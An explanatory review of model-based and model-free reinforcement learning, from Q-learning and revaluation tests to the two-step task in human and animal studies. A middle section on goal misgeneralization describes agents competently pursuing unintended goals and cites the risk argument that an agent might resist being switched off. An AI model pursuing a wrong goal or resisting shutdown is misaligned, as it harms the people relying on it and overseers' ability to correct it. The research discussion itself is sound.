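# Model-based and model-free agents: does the distinction predict generalization and risk?

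## What model-based and model-free mean

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from reward, by trial and error, which actions to take. The agent may be a program that plays video games, a robot or, when neuroscientists use the theory, a rat or a person. Reinforcement learning researchers and neuroscientists both divide ways of learning into two classes. Model-based methods use a model of the environment to predict what each action would lead to, and choose an action based on that prediction. Model-free methods skip this prediction and choose using a record of which actions have led to reward before.

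People have also tried to use this classification to predict how an agent will behave in situations it never met in training, whether it might competently pursue a wrong goal, and how dangerous it could become. Whether the classification supports these predictions depends on what the two labels describe, which varies between writers.

### States, actions and values

Textbooks set the problem up as a Markov decision process. At each moment the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and pays out a reward. The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and the reward function $R(s')$ gives the reward to expect on arriving there. Both belong to the environment. What the agent controls is its policy $\pi(a|s)$, the rule that fixes how likely it is to take each action in each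 state. (Outside toy problems an agent rarely sees the full state, so Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions to the next action.)

The value function $V(s)$ is the total future reward that the agent can expect from state $s$, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It depends on the policy as well as the state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, illustrates this with a small grid in which walking off a cliff costs 100 points and reaching the goal earns 50. Squares near both the cliff and the goal have low value for an agent that moves at random, because it often falls off, but high value for an agent that always walks safely to the goal. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted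 total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

### Looking up and looking ahead

Q-learning is the standard example of a model-free algorithm. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every pair of state and action. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

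The bracketed expression is the prediction error. Its first two terms, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action $a'$ available in the new state, add up to a new estimate of the action's value, and the old estimate is subtracted from it. The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. The transition function does not appear in the formula because the environment supplies $s'$. To act, the agent chooses the action with the highest value in the row for its current state.

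A planner works out the same quantity afresh when it has to choose. Write $\hat{T}$, $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{V}$ for the agent's own estimates of the transition function, the reward function and the value function. One step of planning is then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s'|s,a)\,\big[\hat{R}(s') + \gamma \hat{V}(s')\big]$$

For each state an action might lead to, the planner adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of that state and weights the sum by the state's probability. The total of these weighted sums is the action's score, and the planner picks the action with the highest score. To plan two steps deep, it replaces $\hat{V}(s')$ with the result of the same calculation from $s'$, and deeper planning repeats this substitution. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with depth, so practical planners search a limited number of sequences, or only a few steps ahead. Jensen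 explains that a planner that stops at a fixed depth commonly uses cached values for the states where its search ends. Most working planners therefore contain a good deal of what people call model-free machinery.

In Jensen's simulations, the model-based agent learned a good policy from less experience than the Q-learner but took much more computing time per episode. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off in terms of queries. Given enough time, an agent with a model can answer almost any question about the future, while a cached value stores the answer to only one.

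### The revaluation test

For example, an agent at a junction can go Left to a room worth 10 or Right to a room worth 4. The trip ends in either room, so there are no later rewards to discount. After plenty of practice, the planner and the Q-learner both value Left at 10 and Right at 4 and go Left every time, so nobody could tell them apart from their choices alone.

Now the experimenter empties the left room and lets the agent see that it is empty, perhaps by carrying the agent there, without the agent choosing Left. The planner's estimate of that room drops to 0. At the junction it computes 0 for Left and 4 for Right, so it goes Right on the first try. The Q-learner's entry for *choosing Left at the junction* is still 10, because the update rule changes that entry only after the agent makes that choice. The Q-learner goes Left and finds nothing, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the entry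 falls to 5. That is still more than the 4 for Right, so it goes Left again, and the entry falls to 2.5. It goes Right on the third try.

The number of wasted visits depends on the learning rate. The Q-learner wastes two here, but it would waste nine at a rate of 0.1, and one even at 1, the highest possible rate. The two agents differ in their first choice after the change, before any new trial and error. A revaluation test changes the worth of an outcome, or the route to it, lets the agent find out about the change, and checks whether its choices adjust before it relearns from experience. Carvalho and colleagues explain that a model helps because a local change in the world usually requires only a local change in the model, such as one number for one room. Cached values depend on everything that happens later, so the same change makes the values of all the choices leading up to it wrong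 at once.

The test for changed routes keeps the rooms the same but swaps the corridors, so Left now leads to the room worth 4. The agent again learns of the swap without making the choice itself. A planner updates $\hat{T}$ and goes Right.

Both tests are useful because one strategy, the successor representation, passes the reward test without planning but fails the route test. It is a stored prediction of how often each state will follow from a given starting point. For Left, it would hold 1 for the left room and 0 for the right room. The agent multiplies these numbers by the current rewards, so it values Left at 0 as soon as it knows that the left room is empty. But if the corridors are swapped, the stored 1 and 0 are out of date. A 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change. According to *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal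 Differences* (2019), participants did significantly better with changed rewards than with changed routes, but they did adjust somewhat to the changed routes. This pattern fits neither pure planning nor a pure successor representation.

### Three things the labels can describe

"Model-free" can describe how an agent was trained, what knowledge it contains, or what it does when choosing an action.

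Zhu defines the terms by how an agent is trained. Model-based reinforcement learning learns or uses a predictive model of the environment, for planning or for improving the policy, while model-free reinforcement learning learns policies or values directly from experience, without explicitly constructing such a model. Carvalho and colleagues refer instead to the information in the agent, writing that a model-free agent "by definition has no access to" an estimate of the transition function. Jensen refers to computation, describing model-based learning as simulating the consequences of actions at decision time.

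The three coincide in a Q-learner with a table, but they can differ in other agents. The table holds only action values, so it contains no world model (no information from which one could predict the consequences of the agent's actions), and the agent has nothing to plan with.

Take Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1991. A Dyna agent learns a model of the world, uses it to generate imagined experience between real actions, and trains ordinary Q-values on the results. When it acts, it looks up the values. Its training is model-based and it holds a world model, yet it does no planning at the moment of choice. Put it in the two-room maze and give it a pause after it has seen the empty room: two imagined trips to the left do the work of two real ones, and it passes the revaluation test. (Jensen notes that a plain memory buffer of past experiences can stand in for the model.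 A buffer full of old trips would keep replaying the 10, and that agent would fail.)

Another of Jensen's agents learns state values by trial and error and uses a one-step model of the world to see which neighbouring state is best. Jensen classes this method as model-free, even though it uses a model. When Jensen moved the goal after 40 episodes, an agent that planned whole paths and an agent with a successor representation, both given the new rewards, adapted rapidly. The one-step agent did not, because it still relied on values learned before the move. Using a model is evidently not enough for an agent to adapt; the model has to cover enough steps to reach the change.

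The distinction is hard to apply to large neural networks trained by model-free algorithms, which is the case that matters for modern AI. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out that such a network could still plan if training had led it to implicitly encode possible outcomes and ways to bring them about. They call the extent to which existing networks do this an important open question. Zhu likewise observes that even a plain policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. A model-free algorithm leaves out a component designed to hold a model, but nothing in it prevents a model from forming in the network.

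| Agent | Training algorithm | Holds a world model? | Plans when it acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning table | Model-free | No | No |
| Planner with a learned model | Model-based | Yes | Yes |
| Dyna with a learned model | Model-based | Yes | No |
| Large network trained on reward alone | Model-free | The label leaves it open | The label leaves it open |

The clearest usage reserves "model-based" and "model-free" for algorithms, "world model" for information, and "planning" for computation. Many disagreements about what model-free agents can do are between people who are thinking of different columns of this table.

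### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is the failure that people most wanted the labels to predict. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an agent that keeps its capabilities in a new kind of situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In the paper's best-known example, an agent learned to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level and, when the coin was elsewhere, still ran skilfully to the right-hand end. An incompetent agent would instead fall into pits or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

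They also give a formal criterion. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did in the new environment, and compare two explanations of it. On the first, something is pursuing some reward function $R$; on the second, a fixed policy $d$ is simply running, with no objective behind it. Averaging over the candidates of each kind, with prior weights $w$, gives

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R w(R)\,p(\tau|R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d w(d)\,p(\tau|d)$$

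A common choice makes $p(\tau|R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so trajectories with higher reward under $R$ are exponentially more likely. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system. Its definition requires the system to have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but to behave in a way that fits some other goal instead. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

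Neither definition refers to models or planning, so a link between the failure and the kind of agent would have to be an empirical finding. The failure can also be hard to identify. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in realistic settings a wrong goal often comes with capability failures, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In the two-room maze, for example, the Q-learner that walks smoothly to an empty room twice could be competently pursuing the goal "go left", or it could just be slow to update.

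### Why the labels looked like a shortcut

The hope had a reasonable basis. Langosco and colleagues remark that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward function. A planner represents these separately, as $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{R}$, so the first could be right while the second is wrong. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model has a systematic bias, improving the transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong thing. A Q-table combines dynamics and reward into one number per action, which might suggest that such an agent has only habits and no goal that could be wrong.

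Rohin Shah's earlier post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, one that searches through the possible continuations and one that reads its moves from a lookup table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searcher then still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. This is in effect a revaluation test for rewards. Shah argued that calling an agent goal-directed means claiming that one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve its goal. Arguments about AI risk depend on predictions of this kind, for example that an agent will resist being switched off because it could not then reach its goal.

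In February 2020 Adam Shimi, who was trying to define goal-directedness precisely, connected the two ideas in a post titled *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* Sutton and Barto's standard textbook links model-based learning to what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing what actions lead to and what those outcomes are worth. It links model-free learning to habits, which the right stimulus triggers more or less automatically. Shimi thought this distinction sounded very much like the one between Shah's searcher and lookup table. If the two matched, anyone who knew whether an agent was model-based or model-free would know whether to expect it to pursue goals in unfamiliar situations.

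Shah partly agreed, replying that model-based agents are typically goal-directed because they typically search a world model for a course of action that earns high reward. But Shah added that powerful model-free agents usually look goal-directed too, and gave as examples OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, and the game-playing program AlphaZero with its search switched off. Shah also saw a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed cognition, with no clear dividing line. When Shimi asked whether what mattered was the model's form or its use, Shah answered that there might be no model at all. For example, an agent hard-coded to solve mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall still seems somewhat goal-directed, though it is hard to find a model in it. Another commenter came close to the distinction between training and computation by separating the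 question of whether a system is well described as an agent from the question of which abstractions its programmers used to build it.

Shah's game-playing examples seriously weaken the equation, but they rest on how the systems look from outside. They leave open whether those networks rely on a very large set of good habits or do something like planning that nobody designed, and the two would behave differently in situations far enough from training. Shimi later moved towards behaviour as well, writing in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* that what people care about in goal-directedness is a range of possible behaviours, some of them worrying. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* keeps the idea of a continuum, placing simple dynamical systems, organisms and language models along one, and proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store goal information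 from systems that only appear to. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measurement can be objective, whether it starts from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Even if they are right, a revaluation test is still useful, because it only requires recording what an agent chose after a known change, not deciding whether the agent really has goals. Psychologists ran such tests on rats long before anyone tried them on neural networks, and the two-step task, a two-stage choice experiment, was later used to study the same contrast in human volunteers.

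## The two-step task and the case for two systems in the brain

### Habits and goals in rats

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that reward strengthens the link between a situation and the action an animal took in it. On this account, a rat presses a lever because pressing was rewarded before, and it has learned nothing about the food itself. In the 1940s Edward Tolman argued that animals also learn what their actions lead to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that the two theories differ on what happens when the rat no longer wants the food or the lever no longer delivers it. The rat should press less if Tolman is right and carry on as before if Thorndike is.

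Psychologists turned the first change into a standard experiment called outcome devaluation, a revaluation test for rewards. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the typical version. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, either by feeding the rats many of them or by pairing them with illness. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive, so they cannot relearn by trial and error.

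Each theory was right about some rats. After moderate training, rats press much less for a devalued pellet, as goal-directed animals should, but after extensive training they keep pressing out of habit. Extensive training did not, however, produce a habit in rats that had learned two different actions for two different foods, which still responded to devaluation. Entering the magazine, the last step before the food, also remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, though the evidence for this is weaker. In one experiment the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the healthy rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

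Lesion studies also supplied the best argument for two separate systems. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine. When researchers damaged its dorsolateral part, or cut off the dopamine supply to it, rats learned the task fairly normally but did not form the habit, and they stopped pressing for devalued food even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, had the opposite effect, and rats kept pressing for devalued food even after only moderate training. It is hard to see how damage to a single mechanism that becomes less flexible with practice could produce both results.

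### The less uncertain controller wins

Daw, Niv and Dayan identified the habit system with model-free learning in the dorsolateral striatum, and the goal-directed system with model-based planning in the prefrontal cortex. Recordings of dopamine neurons already supported the link between habits and model-free learning, because the neurons' activity resembles the prediction error in model-free learning. But a brain with two systems needs a way to choose between them when they disagree.

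Their proposal was that the brain should trust whichever controller is less uncertain. In their model each controller holds a probability distribution over the value of each action, where an ordinary Q-learner holds a single number. The mean of the distribution is the controller's best estimate, and the variance measures its uncertainty. The value that guides behaviour is then

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{mean of } Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) & \text{if } \operatorname{Var} Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) < \operatorname{Var} Q_{\text{cache}}(s,a) \\ \text{mean of } Q_{\text{cache}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

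where "plan" marks the planner's estimate and "cache" the stored model-free one. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds. A controller that knows a lever pays exactly half the time is not uncertain about it, even though each press is a gamble.

The two controllers make errors for different reasons. A planner makes better use of limited experience, because new information spreads slowly through cached values, from each state to the one before it. But a real planner has to skip some branches of the search, so the model adds a little noise for every step searched and none for looking up a cached value.

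Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain and the rat is goal-directed. With practice, the cache's estimates become more certain than the planner's, which are limited by noise in the search, and the rat acts from habit. This happens for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not for magazine entry, which needs one step less of search. When there are two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each. Both controllers also gradually discount old evidence to allow for changes in the world, so the cache never gathers enough data for its estimates to become more certain than the planner's. In simulations, the model reproduced the whole pattern of results from the rats.

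The weakest part of this explanation is the search noise, because the switch to habit depends on it and nobody had measured it. The simulations also matched only the broad pattern of the rat data, and Daw, Niv and Dayan acknowledged that there was little evidence about where the brain might compare the two uncertainties. Even if this explanation is wrong, the rat experiments count against sorting whole agents into two kinds. A well-trained rat can press the lever out of habit and still be goal-directed about the magazine. To predict what it will do after a change, we need to know how long it trained and how far the action is from the reward.

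### A test on every trial

Outcome devaluation changes the value of a reward once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the two-step task so that outcome values keep changing and every trial tests how people respond. Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner.

Each trial begins with a choice between two options, A and B, labelled with Tibetan characters. The participant has two seconds to choose. Option A leads to one screen, say pink, with probability 0.7 and another, say blue, with probability 0.3, while option B has the reverse probabilities. Each screen offers two new options, and the participant picks one and wins either some money or nothing. The chances of winning for these four second-stage options drift slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.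 The probabilities of reaching each screen stay fixed. Participants knew this beforehand, and knew that each first-stage option led mostly to one of the screens, but they had to find out which.

Rare transitions separate the two strategies. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner took A and got money, so it becomes more likely to take A again. A planner learns that something on the blue screen is worth having, and B is the better way to get there, so it becomes more likely to switch. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, simulated both kinds of agent on the original task and found this pattern:

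| Previous trial | Model-free agent's next first choice | Model-based agent's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

### The hybrid model, with one trial worked through

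People might also mix the two strategies. To measure the mixture, Daw and colleagues used a hybrid model that Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, had introduced a year earlier. It computes both kinds of value for each first-stage option and takes a weighted average:

$$Q_{\text{net}} = w\,Q_{\text{MB}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}$$

A weight $w$ of 1 describes a pure planner and a weight of 0 a pure model-free learner. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, set out the rest of the equations. The model-based value of A is 0.7 times the value of the best pink option plus 0.3 times the value of the best blue option. The model-free value of A changes twice in each trial, first when the screen appears and again when the outcome does:

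$$Q_{\text{MF}}(A) \leftarrow Q_{\text{MF}}(A) + \alpha\,\delta_1 + \alpha\lambda\,\delta_2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The first error, $\delta_1$, is the value of the second-stage option the person picks minus the old value of A. The second, $\delta_2$, is the reward minus the value of that second-stage option. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of $\delta_2$ is used to update the value of A.

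Take the trial above, with a choice of A, a rare transition to blue and a reward of 1. Let every value start at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$, so that the first choice gets full credit. The winning blue option rises from 0.5 to $0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.75$, while the other second-stage options stay at 0.5. The planner now computes

$$Q_{\text{MB}}(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$
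$$Q_{\text{MB}}(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

and prefers B. For the model-free learner $\delta_1$ is 0 and $\delta_2$ is 0.5, so A rises to 0.75 and B stays at 0.5. With $w = 0.5$ the hybrid arrives at

$$Q_{\text{net}}(A) = 0.5 \times 0.575 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.6625$$
$$Q_{\text{net}}(B) = 0.5 \times 0.675 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

and prefers A. The model-free side wins despite the equal weights because full credit moved its values further apart, by 0.25 against the planner's 0.1. On this trial the hybrid would prefer B only if $w$ were above about 0.71.

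Preferring A does not mean always choosing it. The model turns values into probabilities with

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[Q_{\text{net}}(A) - Q_{\text{net}}(B)]}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes choices more consistent. With $\beta = 5$, close to the median that Daw and colleagues estimated for first-stage choices, the hybrid repeats A 59% of the time. A pure model-free learner would repeat it 78% of the time and a pure planner 38%. One choice therefore says very little about anyone's $w$, and researchers have to estimate it from a long run of trials.

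### What the first experiment found

Participants in Daw and colleagues' study showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a first choice after a reward, like a model-free learner, but the effect of the reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a planner. Both effects were highly significant across the group. The median $w$ was 0.39, and the middle half of participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The median $\lambda$ was 0.57, so the final reward was only partly credited to the first choice.

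The hybrid model fitted the pooled data much better than either pure strategy, but the evidence for individuals was patchier. The hybrid fitted significantly better than the pure model-free model for only 5 of the 17 people, though it beat the pure planning model for 14. A single session of 201 trials was enough to detect some planning in the group, but often not in a particular person.

The brain scans separated the two systems less cleanly than the theory of two separate controllers had suggested. Daw and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Earlier studies had found signals in the ventral striatum that looked like model-free prediction errors. If a separate model-free system produced these signals, they should not have depended on the transition probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, even in people whose choices did. Daw and colleagues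 found model-free prediction errors there, but including the planner's predictions as well improved the fit to brain activity. People whose choices showed more planning also had a larger model-based component in the right ventral striatum, with a modest correlation ($r^2 = 0.28$).

Daw and colleagues concluded that their results "challenge the notion of a separate model-free learner". They suggested that a planner's predictions might help train habits, which the brain could then carry out without planning again. A Dyna agent does something similar when it trains its Q-values on imagined experience. The experiment is strong evidence that people use two kinds of computation, but much weaker evidence that separate parts of the brain carry them out.

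### Do people plan more when it pays?

If the brain arbitrates between strategies, people should plan more when planning earns more. The original two-step task cannot test this. Kool and colleagues simulated it with many learning rates and values of $\beta$, and found that agents with a high $w$ earned no more than agents with a low one. One reason is that the chances of winning drift slowly within a narrow range, so the best option is seldom much better than the rest. Kool and colleagues then designed a version in which planning earns more, and people relied more on planning without anyone telling them to.

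*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn such a preference from experience and carry it into a new situation. The 140 participants, all psychology students, played a game that starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one, where an alien hands out points. The game has no rare transitions, and the strategies differ in what they learn about the pair the player did not see. After a good result on the red planet, a planner also values the red-bound ship in the other pair, while a model-free learner values only the ship it took.

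For the first 125 trials, one group usually saw the same pair twice in a row (80% of the time), while the other usually saw the pairs alternate. A planner can apply what it learns from one pair to the other, which is more useful when the pairs alternate. Both groups then played 125 identical test trials, with repeats and alternations equally common. There, the average $w$ was 0.67 for the group used to repeats and 0.79 for the group used to alternation, a fairly small difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

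Everyone took the same test, so differences in the test trials cannot explain this gap. The evidence for the gap is not very strong, though. Held and colleagues used a one-sided significance test, and they found no reliable difference between the groups when they directly analysed how often people returned to the same planet. The fitted weight may reflect a difference that the simpler analysis missed, but the effect needs to be replicated before it can support strong conclusions.

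Practice turns rats' lever pressing into a habit. But Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, gave 20 people five training sessions on the two-step task and found that their choices did not become substantially more habitual. Daw and colleagues had also seen no drift towards habit within their single session. These results are compatible with the uncertainty theory, because rewards that keep changing should keep planning useful. However, the human task has not reproduced the effect of long training that the theory was built to explain.

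### Recordings from single neurons

Functional MRI pools the activity of many neurons, so it cannot show whether individual cells carry one kind of value or both. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, recorded from 661 single neurons while two macaques played a version of the two-step task over 57 sessions. The neurons were in two areas of the frontal lobe, the anterior cingulate cortex (240 neurons) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (187), and two parts of the striatum, the caudate (115) and the putamen (119). In this version of the task, a simulated planner earned slightly more reward per trial (1.30 units) than a simulated model-free learner (1.24), and a random player earned about 1.00. The monkeys' choices reflected both strategies, but mostly planning.

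In the anterior cingulate, 30% of neurons tracked model-based values but not model-free ones, and another 18% tracked both. In the other three areas, 19 to 24% tracked only model-based values and 4 to 8% tracked both. Activity in the anterior cingulate also reflected whether a transition had been common or rare, and continued to do so until the outcome appeared.

Perhaps the most telling result came from the caudate. After a common transition, its activity rose with the value of the option the monkey had chosen, but after a rare transition it rose with the value of the option the monkey had *not* chosen. That unchosen option is the one that usually leads to where the monkey had just arrived. A simple cached value would not switch from one option to the other in this way.

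The evidence for a separate model-free system was weaker. Neurons in both parts of the striatum responded positively to the current reward and negatively to the previous one, as a prediction error should. However, Miranda and colleagues note that planners and model-free learners use the same error when the outcome appears, so this response does not distinguish between them. Model-free value signals were also weaker, and less specific to the striatum, than they had expected from earlier work. They suggest that the long training before the recordings may have pushed the monkeys towards planning, which would be the opposite of its effect on rats pressing a lever.

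A reviewer of the study objected that recordings cannot show whether these signals drive the monkeys' choices, and Miranda and colleagues agreed. They pointed to an earlier experiment on mice, in which switching off the anterior cingulate made the animals worse at using the transitions but not at using the rewards. That experiment is better evidence that the area contributes to planning, at least in mice.

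### A larger study of human brains

Seventeen people are too few to study how the brains of people who plan differ from those of people who do not. In *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*, Ding, Cockburn and colleagues (2026) scanned 179 people on a variant of the task. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that tracks how much people value their options, model-based signals were strong in people whose choices showed planning and weak in the others. Model-free signals appeared in everyone, even when they seemed to have little influence on the person's choices.

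This result fits an older idea that the brain runs the model-free system by default and brings in planning when needed. It is nearly the opposite of the macaque result, where model-based values stood out and model-free values were faint. The difference could come from the species, the monkeys' long training or the measurement methods, and we can't tell which from either study. The human result shows that finding a model-free value in a brain is not enough to predict behaviour, since people who mainly plan have such values too.

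In the doctoral thesis *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, which contains an earlier version of the study, Ding (2025) sorted the same number of participants by their choices and reaction times. Of these, 44 were mainly model-based, 33 were mainly model-free and 40 mixed the two strategies. The remaining 62, more than a third, showed little sign of either. An average $w$ for the whole group would hide these 62 people, because the hybrid model places everyone somewhere between model-based and model-free.

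Ding and colleagues also looked at how people learn the transitions. A planner that arrives somewhere unexpected should register a state prediction error, the mismatch between where it expected to go and where it ended up, and use this to correct its model. In people whose choices and value signals showed no planning, this error signal was impaired in two areas that normally carry it, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus. Ding and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have trouble forming an accurate model of the task. The choices of someone who plans with a bad model could then look much like those of someone who does not plan at all.

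## Why behaviour alone did not separate the two systems

Habits can also look like planning. This is a more serious problem than the reverse, because researchers had taken one pattern of choices in the two-step task as evidence that people predict the consequences of their actions. The task compares a planner with only one simple kind of model-free learner, and the hybrid model scores any other agent as a mixture of the two.

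### Habits that look like planning

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), co-written by Peter Dayan, who had also helped to write the 2005 theory of two competing controllers, used simulations to show how the two-step task could mislead. The paper focused on versions for animals, which often stop trying when planning earns little more than a simpler strategy. On the original task planning has no advantage, as Kool and colleagues also found. The best-tuned planner in the simulations won on 55.7% of trials and the best-tuned simple model-free learner on 55.8%. The paper's "reduced" version raises the probability of common transitions to 80% and puts only one option on each second screen. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. On this version the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free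 learner on 59.4%.

The clearer pay-offs also made the standard analysis unreliable. In the reduced task, the simple model-free learner showed the planner's pattern of repeating a choice after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, although it ignores transitions. If A is the better option, choosing A leads to one of the planner's two "repeat" cases 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for a common transition with a reward, plus 0.2 × 0.8 for a rare one without). Choosing the worse option leads to them only 20% of the time. The "repeat" cases therefore occur mostly when the agent has already learned to prefer the better option, and it keeps choosing that option. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known statistical correction for the tendency to repeat good choices removes this false signal. The signal was very small in the original task.

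No such correction works for another agent they built, which they called "reward-as-cue". It is model-free, but it treats the result of the last trial as a signal for the next choice. A trial can end in four ways, with a win or no win on the pink screen or on the blue one. For each ending the agent stores one value for A and one for B, eight numbers in all. When it takes action $a$ after ending $x$ and receives reward $r$ (1 or 0), it updates

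$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(x,a)\,]$$

As before, A usually leads to pink and B to blue. Suppose the agent is still choosing at random and has just won on the pink screen. Pink is then the better-paying screen with probability 0.8. If the agent now chooses A, it wins with probability

$$0.8\,(0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2) + 0.2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.608$$

where the first bracket covers the case in which pink pays better and the second the case in which blue does. (This ignores the occasional swap between the two trials.) For B the probability is 0.392. With practice the agent therefore settles on A after a win on pink. In the same way it learns to choose B after a win on blue, B after no win on pink, and A after no win on blue.

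Suppose the agent chooses A, lands on blue, the less likely screen, and wins. Its rule after a win on blue is to choose B, so it switches, as a planner would. It also matches the planner in the other three cases. But its eight numbers contain no information about where A or B leads, and it doesn't predict consequences when it chooses. Once it has learned its four rules, it never needs to change them, even when the screens swap reward rates.

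An experimenter can tell this agent from a planner by looking at older trials, which affect only the planner's choices. A more sophisticated "latent-state" agent is harder to distinguish. It keeps a running estimate of the probability that pink is currently the better screen, updates the estimate with Bayes' rule after every trial, and usually chooses A when pink is more likely to be better and B otherwise. This agent earned about as much as the planner and made very similar choices, and the influence of older trials faded gradually in both. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the data better, but the differences were small, and they had 100,000 simulated trials from each agent, compared with the 200 or so that a person usually does.

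Akam and colleagues doubted that these strategies explained most results from people, who do few trials and are usually told beforehand how the task works. The concern is greater for animals. The macaques in the single-neuron study by Miranda and colleagues played for 57 sessions, which may well be enough to learn that a win on one screen calls for a particular choice. As one remedy, Akam and colleagues suggested reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A leads mostly to blue. A fixed rule from outcomes to choices then stops working, while a planner can update its model. The reversal is in effect a revaluation test for changed routes.

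### Planning that looks like habit

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), on a poster titled *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated the reverse confusion by giving pure planners mistaken ideas about the task. One planner assumed that one first-stage symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another used a learning rate of 0.8 for outcomes after common transitions and 0.2 for outcomes after rare ones, as a person might who thinks that accidents don't count.

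Suppose the planner that discounts accidents starts the original task with every value at 0.5. It chooses A, makes the common transition to pink and wins. The winning pink option rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so A is now worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 and B is worth 0.62, and the planner prefers A by 0.16. If it instead wins after a rare transition to blue, the blue option rises only to 0.6, and the planner prefers B by just 0.04. After a trial without a win it has no preference, because the other option on that screen is still worth 0.5. On average, then, winning makes this planner more likely to repeat its first choice, which researchers read as a model-free effect. When Feher da Silva and Hare fitted the usual hybrid model to the choices of their two mistaken planners, both wrongly appeared to be mixtures of model-based and model-free systems.

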